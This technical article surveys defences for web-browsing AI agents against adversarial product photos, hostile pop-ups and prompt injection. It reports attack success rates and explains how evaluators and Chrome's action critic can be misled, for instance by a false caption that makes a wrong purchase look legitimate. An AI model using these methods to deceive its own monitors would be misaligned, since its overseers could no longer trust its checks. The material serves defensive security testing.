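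An evaluator can check a price or a delivery address against the shop's own order page, which a seller can't edit. Colour is harder to check, because the photo, the title and the description all come from the seller. The best available evidence may be a second reading that the same perturbation doesn't affect, such as one from a model that looks at the photo directly. An evaluator that reads no page content, like the isolated critic in Google's Chrome browser, is well protected but can't check the colour of a blanket. If the evaluator would only read the same captions as the core model, the developer should give it a different source or leave the evaluator out.

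The action that follows a rejection matters as much as the verdict. Let h be the share of tasks in which the first attempt achieves the attacker's goal, r the share in which the evaluator rejects such an attempt, and s the share in which a second attempt achieves the goal. Then

ASR with a retry = h − r + s
ASR with a stop = h − r

An evaluator that can only stop the agent can't raise the ASR above h, however badly an attacker corrupts it. In the breakdown by Wu, Shah and colleagues, h was 31%. The clean evaluator rejected hijacked attempts in 13% of tasks and the attacked one in 10%. If the agent had stopped after each rejection, the ASR would have been 18% with the clean evaluator and 21% with the attacked one, so even the attacked evaluator would have made the agent safer.

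This works only if the verdict comes before an action that the agent can't undo, such as placing the order. The user would also have had to step in after every rejection, and the clean evaluator rejected 27% of all first attempts and the attacked one 30%. A seller who wants to keep an agent from buying a competitor's blanket could also benefit from false rejections.

Reflection is useful because it lets the agent retry, so an agent that stops instead of retrying gets the protection but loses the gain in completed tasks. A developer could try removing the rejected listing from the page before the second attempt, or allowing retries only for tasks that involve no payment. These studies tested neither option.

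For a component that makes ordinary work better and attacks worse, a rough comparison of costs can help. Let q be the share of sessions in which the agent meets an attack, g the gain in completed tasks without an attack, and d the rise in ASR. If a completed task is worth V and a hijacked one costs C, the component is worth adding when

(1 − q) × g × V > q × d × C

Koh and colleagues gained 1.5 points on ordinary tasks from the small tree search that Wu, Shah and colleagues attacked, and the attack on both components raised the ASR by seven points. If one session in 100 meets an attack, the search is worth adding as long as the harm from a hijack is less than about 21 times the value of a completed task. If one session in ten meets an attack, the limit drops to about twice the value of a completed task. The harm from buying the wrong blanket might fall between those limits, while the harm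 from a leaked password would probably exceed both.

Both inputs are small enough that they could be due to chance. The larger search gained 12.5 points, which would justify much more risk, but nobody has measured its ASR. A developer should measure g and d on the agent's own tasks, and count harmful actions that the search tried and then abandoned.

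## Choosing defences and retesting them

A defence may cost money, time or completed tasks, and it may stop only the attacks its designers had in mind. The options below run from changing one component to limiting the whole agent:

| Option | Example | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a component | Drop the captioner | Tasks that depended on captions | The attacker targets the core model instead |
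| Harden a component | Use a captioner trained on perturbed images | Training, and some accuracy on clean images | A larger perturbation gets through |
| Compare its output with another reading | Have a second model caption each photo | An extra model call per image | The photo misleads the second model too |
| Restrict what a component reads | Hide sellers' content from the core model | Information the task may need | A false answer gets through in a permitted form |
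| Limit what the agent may do | Ask the user before paying | The user's time | The harmful action resembles the one the user wanted |

### Removing the captioner

If the core model accepts images, the agent may work almost as well without a captioner. GPT-4o completed almost as many of the user's tasks without captions, and an altered photo misled it about a third as often. GPT-4V relied on captions much more. Removing the captioner also leaves the photo on the page, so an attacker who knows the core model's parameters can still use it against that model, as WebMirage did.

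### Prompts and training for the core model

Wu and colleagues tried several defences on the GPT-4o agent with a public captioner, which had an ASR of 31% under the captioner attack. They first used a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) to tell GPT-4o to trust the image when it conflicted with the text, and to ignore hostile instructions. The ASR did not fall. They then used a stricter prompt, telling GPT-4o to stop as soon as it detected a conflict or a hostile instruction, but that didn't help either. Stopping is an easy instruction to follow, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4o seldom detected the conflicts.

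The next test had GPT-4o paraphrase the untrusted text before the core model read it. This lowered the ASR to 27.5%. If the test covered all 200 tasks, that is a difference of seven tasks, which could be due to chance. Paraphrasing may weaken a carefully worded command, but an accurate paraphrase preserves a description such as "a red blanket".

Training may be a better defence than prompting. The captioner attack succeeded less than half as often with GPT-4o as with GPT-4V. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that this is due to instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches a model to rank instructions by their source, but the two models differ in many other ways. A developer who uses a closed model can't add such training, but can compare models on the same false captions before choosing one.

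### Training captioners on perturbed images

A captioner usually starts with an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers that the language part of the model can use. Replacing the encoder with one trained on perturbed images makes it harder for an attacker to force a caption of their choice.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared eight encoders in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches what people wrote about the same picture. Higher scores are better. The attack tried to make the captions as bad as possible, with no value in the image changing by more than 8/255. The last column gives accuracy on questions about text in clean images:

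| Image encoder | Caption score, clean | Caption score, strongest attack | Reading text, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% |
| FARE | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% |

FARE was designed to stay close to the original CLIP, so that developers could swap it into an existing model without retraining the rest. The two AdvXLCLIP encoders were trained on perturbed images at a far larger scale, and Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA to work with them. With these encoders, LLaVA captions clean photos about as well as it does with standard CLIP, but its caption scores fall by more than half under attack.

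The second test is more relevant to a seller, who needs a particular caption. Malik and colleagues took 25 photos, chose three target captions for each, and ran the attack for 10,000 steps. It succeeded nearly every time against the standard encoder. FARE partly resisted at a perturbation limit of 4/255 but mostly failed at 8/255, while LLaVA with AdvXLCLIP-L resisted at both. *Robust-LLaVA*, an earlier 2025 study, used equally long targeted attacks. Testers should do the same, because a short search can make an encoder look safer than it is.

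These results may not hold for the attack on web agents, which allowed changes of 16/256, about twice the largest limit in this test. The difference matters because FARE failed when the limit doubled from 4/255 to 8/255. Tests can use even smaller limits when researchers swap in a robust encoder without retraining the model. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with LLaVA and tested captions at only 2/255.

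Few developers could train such an encoder. *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which introduced the heavily trained model in McDonald and colleagues' reasoning tests, used about 5.1 billion training samples in the first of three stages. Adapting LLaVA to the finished encoder took about a day and a half on four machines with eight graphics processors each. Malik and colleagues tried a shortcut, training LLaVA on perturbed images but keeping the standard encoder. Its average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and it showed no resistance to the strongest attack.

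Several robust encoders are free to download, but they work with LLaVA, whereas VisualWebArena's default captioner is BLIP-2. To use one, a developer would have to switch to a larger captioner. None of the studies of these encoders tested them in an agent, so the developer would need to measure how often the new captioner outputs the attacker's text under perturbations of up to 16/256.

### Adding noise or compressing images

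A site or agent can also alter each photo slightly to try to disrupt the perturbation. Malik and colleagues added random noise to images before the standard LLaVA processed them. Under attack, the model's performance rose from near zero to about the level of the models with robust encoders, and its results on clean images hardly changed. The improvement held even when the attacker optimised the photo over many random samples of noise, but not when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. They therefore recommend noise only where the attacker lacks that knowledge.

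Noise did much less against WebMirage, which makes the core model click the attacker's item. Han and colleagues altered every product photo on the page:

| Change to the photos | User's tasks completed, no attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| Blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Noise up to 8/255 | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Noise up to 16/255 | 58.5% | 45.7% |

The first figure is 100% because the evaluation included only tasks that the agent could complete. The strongest noise halved the attack success rate but made the agent fail two-fifths of its ordinary tasks. None of these attacks was adapted to the change in the photos, so the true protection could be weaker.

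Another defence replaces the short labels on page elements with random six-character codes, so that an attacker can't prepare a photo knowing which label the model must write. In tests with SeeAct on shopping sites, this cut the attack success rate from 93.8% to 11.7%, but it also cut the success rate on clean tasks from 100% to 15.9%. When the agent didn't click the attacker's item, it was therefore probably because, in most cases, it couldn't click correctly at all. Training a model to use random labels might restore its performance, but nobody has tested whether the defence would still work.

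### Captioning each image a second time

The most effective defence that Wu and colleagues tried used GPT-4o to caption each image separately. The new caption replaced the public captioner's text whenever the two conflicted. This reduced the captioner attack's success rate to nearly zero.

Captioning each image requires a paid model call, which meant more than ten calls on 70% of the pages tested. A task that visits eight such pages would need more than 80 extra calls, unless the program saves captions and reuses them for repeated images. A developer could make fewer calls by captioning only the item the agent is about to buy. This would catch a blue blanket described as red, but not a false fact in an answer to the user. Nobody has tested this approach.

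The near-zero figure also applies only to a photo optimised against the public captioner. An attacker who knows about the second captioner can use the CLIP transfer attack, which hijacked 38% of GPT-4o's own captions. Since GPT-4o's caption overrides the other one, the attacker does not need to fool the public captioner. The ASR through these captions could reach 38% if the core model always acted on them, but the 19% for the self-captioning agent is probably a better estimate for GPT-4o. A stronger transfer attack could raise both figures.

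Stopping when the captions disagree would be stricter than overriding one of them, because an attack would then need a single photo that makes both models write the false description. Two models can still make the same mistake. Two models that each missed 30% of attacks would together miss 9% if their errors were independent, and 30% if the same photos fooled both. The tester should measure how often both fail on the same photo instead of multiplying the two rates.

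A second caption doesn't protect the core model's own view of the page. When Han and colleagues tested a consistency check against WebMirage, the attack success rate was still 90.5%, and the agent completed 7.5% fewer ordinary tasks. WebMirage can change what the core model clicks without producing a suspicious caption.

### Hiding untrusted content from the core model

A developer can also keep the attacker's content out of the core model's input. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* describes a system that replaces reviews, comments and other untrusted parts of a page with labelled placeholders. If the core model needs information from a hidden part, it sends a question to a second, isolated model. The answer must be a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so an instruction to visit the attacker's site can't reach the core model.

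In tests with three commercial core models on 100 tasks across ten custom websites, the system didn't reduce the number of tasks completed, but it raised the median cost to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the original. None of the strengthened attacks from *WASP* succeeded. For GitLab tasks that required free text, such as a summary of a feature request, the system had to ask the user to approve the text first.

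A single yes-or-no answer can still convey a false description. If the core model asks whether the seller's blanket is red, a perturbed photo might make the isolated model wrongly answer yes. The researchers call this selection hijacking, and suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating several positive answers as a warning. That could work for a repository that should be unique, but a shop may well sell several red blankets, so several positive answers wouldn't necessarily indicate an attack.

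The system also has to be told which content to hide. Site owners could mark it with about 15 to 30 rules per site. When a language model wrote the rules from the page's structure alone, it found all the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. On a marketplace, the rules would have to cover product photos and titles, which the shop's owner might otherwise trust.

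### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's Chrome browser applies a similar restriction to an evaluator. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the core model proposes before the browser carries it out. The critic approves the action if it serves the user's goal and vetoes it otherwise. It receives only metadata about the action, without the page itself. On the agent graph, this removes one of the attacker's two routes to the evaluator:

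| Edge | Ordinary evaluator | Chrome's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Page to core model | Present | Present |
| Page to evaluator | Present | Removed |
| Core model to evaluator | Actions, and often reasoning | Metadata about the proposed action |
| Evaluator to core model | Feedback after a rejection | Feedback after a veto |

Chrome's critic lacks the edge through which a false caption corrupted the evaluator in Wu and colleagues' tests. But the clean evaluator that lowered the ASR in those tests had an accurate caption, and Chrome's critic has none. It can detect that sending an email is unrelated to buying a blanket, but it can't verify that the blanket is blue because it has no photo.

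The attacker can still influence what the critic reads. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic directly, and doesn't list the fields in the metadata. If the metadata includes a button's label, a web address or text to be typed, an attacker may have chosen some of the words. A false caption could also lead the core model to describe its action as adding the cheapest red blanket to the cart. This matches the request, so the critic would have good reason to approve it. In *Gaming the Judge*, false claims of progress in an agent's reasoning had a similar effect on judges that could also see screenshots.

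After a veto, the core model reads the critic's feedback and makes a new plan, usually from the same hostile page. Retries like this produced many of the successful attacks on the reflexion agent. Chrome limits the risk by letting the core model hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

Google has published no attack success rates for the critic. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a company post from August, confirms that the critic still reads only metadata. The post also mentions automated attack tests but gives no results. The nearest outside evidence is in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), which reports tests of seven browsers with AI agents in January and February. Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for stealing data from another site embedded in the page if a prompt injection succeeded. Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed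 such an attack only on ChatGPT Atlas and did not test the critic separately.

Results for another guard, WebGuard, suggest that a check of this kind could miss attacks that make the agent take ordinary actions. WebGuard rates the risk of each proposed action, but when Han and colleagues used it against WebMirage, the ASR stayed at 91.9%, probably because clicking on a product is a normal step in shopping, whichever product it is.

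A developer can test a similar critic by feeding it proposed actions from a script, without attacking the core model. Half of the harmful actions should depart from the user's task, and half should carry out the task with the wrong item. The developer should then repeat the test with descriptions that make the harmful actions sound legitimate.

### Limiting the agent's actions

Chrome also restricts which sites an agent may use during a task. The design has one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type, although the first release included only the second list. *ceLLMate*'s sandbox sets finer limits by checking the browser's requests to a site. Such limits can stop an agent from sending a password to an unknown address even if an attacker fully controls the core model, but they don't stop the agent from buying the wrong item from a shop the user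 chose.

User confirmation can prevent it. Chrome's agent is meant to pause before a purchase, a payment or a message, and ask the user for permission or let them finish the step. The user can catch the error because the perturbation was designed not to change how the photo looks to a person, so the blanket still looks blue. But this works only if the confirmation shows the photo and the user looks at it. Users are less likely to look when requests are frequent, so the developer should save them for actions that are costly or hard to undo.

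### How fixed attacks overstate protection

Zhang and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark measures how much of a defence's apparent protection remains when the attacker adapts. Its pop-ups look like ordinary ones, such as a request to confirm that the visitor is human, and the harmful address appears only in the page's code. The attacker wants the agent to download a file, enter text in a sign-in form or grant a permission. Combining six pop-ups, these three outcomes and ten websites gives 180 pages for each of two agents, both of which use Qwen3-VL-8B as their core model.

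The table gives the share of attacks completed over 540 runs, for an agent that reads only screenshots and one that also reads a list of page elements:

| Defence | Screenshots only, fixed | Screenshots only, adapted | With element list, fixed | With element list, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| Warning prompt from *WASP* | 97.2% | 98.7% | 93.7% | 97.4% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
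| WARD-2B, a detector | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, a detector | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, an action guard | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

Across all the defences tested, the attack success rate averaged 78% and 81% for the two agents under the fixed attack, and 92% for both under the adapted one. SnapGuard's low rates under the fixed attack came almost entirely from a check of how visually complex the screenshot was, which the plain borders and simple pages in the test happened to trigger. Because the check stopped many attacks for reasons that had little to do with their content, a change in appearance removed most of the protection.

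A detector that does well on one fixed test can fail on another, even before anyone adapts the attack. *WARD* (2026) argues that a detector should inspect both the page's code and the screenshot, because an attack may be visible in only one of them. Its own detector, WARD-2B, was trained partly on attacks that evolved in response to it. WARD-2B reduced the rate of completed attacks to zero for both agents on pop-ups from an older benchmark, VPI-Bench, where the harmful task is stated openly. It stopped almost none of the new benchmark's fixed pop-ups, which hide their purpose.

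In VPI-Bench, the agent with the element list and no defence tried to follow the injected instruction in 98.8% of runs but completed the harm in only 35.1%. It succeeded in 59 of the 63 runs that required uploading a file, but in only 1 of the 108 that also required editing or deleting a file. The agent's lack of skill prevented most of the harm, so a more capable core model could raise the 35.1% even if the attack and defence stayed the same.

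Retraining a detector on the new attacks can increase false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B this way, the rate of completed attacks on the fixed pages fell to zero for both agents, but the detector also raised alarms on 38.9% and 76.7% of harmless pop-ups, up from 1.1%. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general more than to recognise harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues report no new search for an attack on the retrained detector, so the zero applies only to a fixed attack.

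The high rates come from a small core model, and Huang and colleagues found that some newer commercial models seldom click on hostile pop-ups. But changing the core model isn't a reliable fix. Zhang and colleagues took the adapted pages that had worked on Qwen in at least two of three runs and tried them on two other open models, where more than 80% of attacks succeeded whichever defence was used. The benchmark also leaves out pixel perturbations, so we can't tell from it which of these defences would stop an altered product photo.

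### A procedure for retesting

A developer who has added or changed a defence can retest the agent in this order:

1. Choose the highest acceptable ASR and the largest acceptable loss of completed tasks before seeing any results.
2. Run the user's ordinary tasks with and without the defence, and record completed tasks, false alarms and cost. Include harmless pages that resemble the attack, such as genuine sign-in requests and photos with natural grain.
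3. Repeat the attack that worked before. If it still works, the defence has failed and there is no need to go further.
4. Search for a new attack with the defence in place, using the same budget as before and assuming the attacker knows how the defence works. Include attacks on the defence itself, such as a photo aimed at the second captioner.
5. Freeze the best attack and measure it on new tasks, with and without the defence. Record what passes along the edges on either side of the defence, attempted and completed harm, and the user's success rate.

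If none of n independent attacks succeeds, the true ASR could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 tasks, that upper bound is 1.5%, and it applies only to the attack tested.

Later changes don't always require repeating the whole procedure. If the core model changes, the tester can reuse the captioner's hijack rate and start by giving the new model false captions. If the captioner changes, or the site resizes photos differently, the tester needs to run a new search with the image attacks. A change to an evaluator's prompt affects both its verdicts and its feedback, so the tester should run the agent to the end of its second attempt.

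Automation makes frequent retesting practical. Google's Chrome team starts from attacks that security researchers wrote, uses language models to produce variations, and runs them against the agent on isolated test sites. According to Parker, engineers use the ASR from these tests to check each change they make. A smaller team could retest with its own successful attacks, as long as it also searches for new ones. A defence repeatedly adjusted to stop the old attacks may stop few others.
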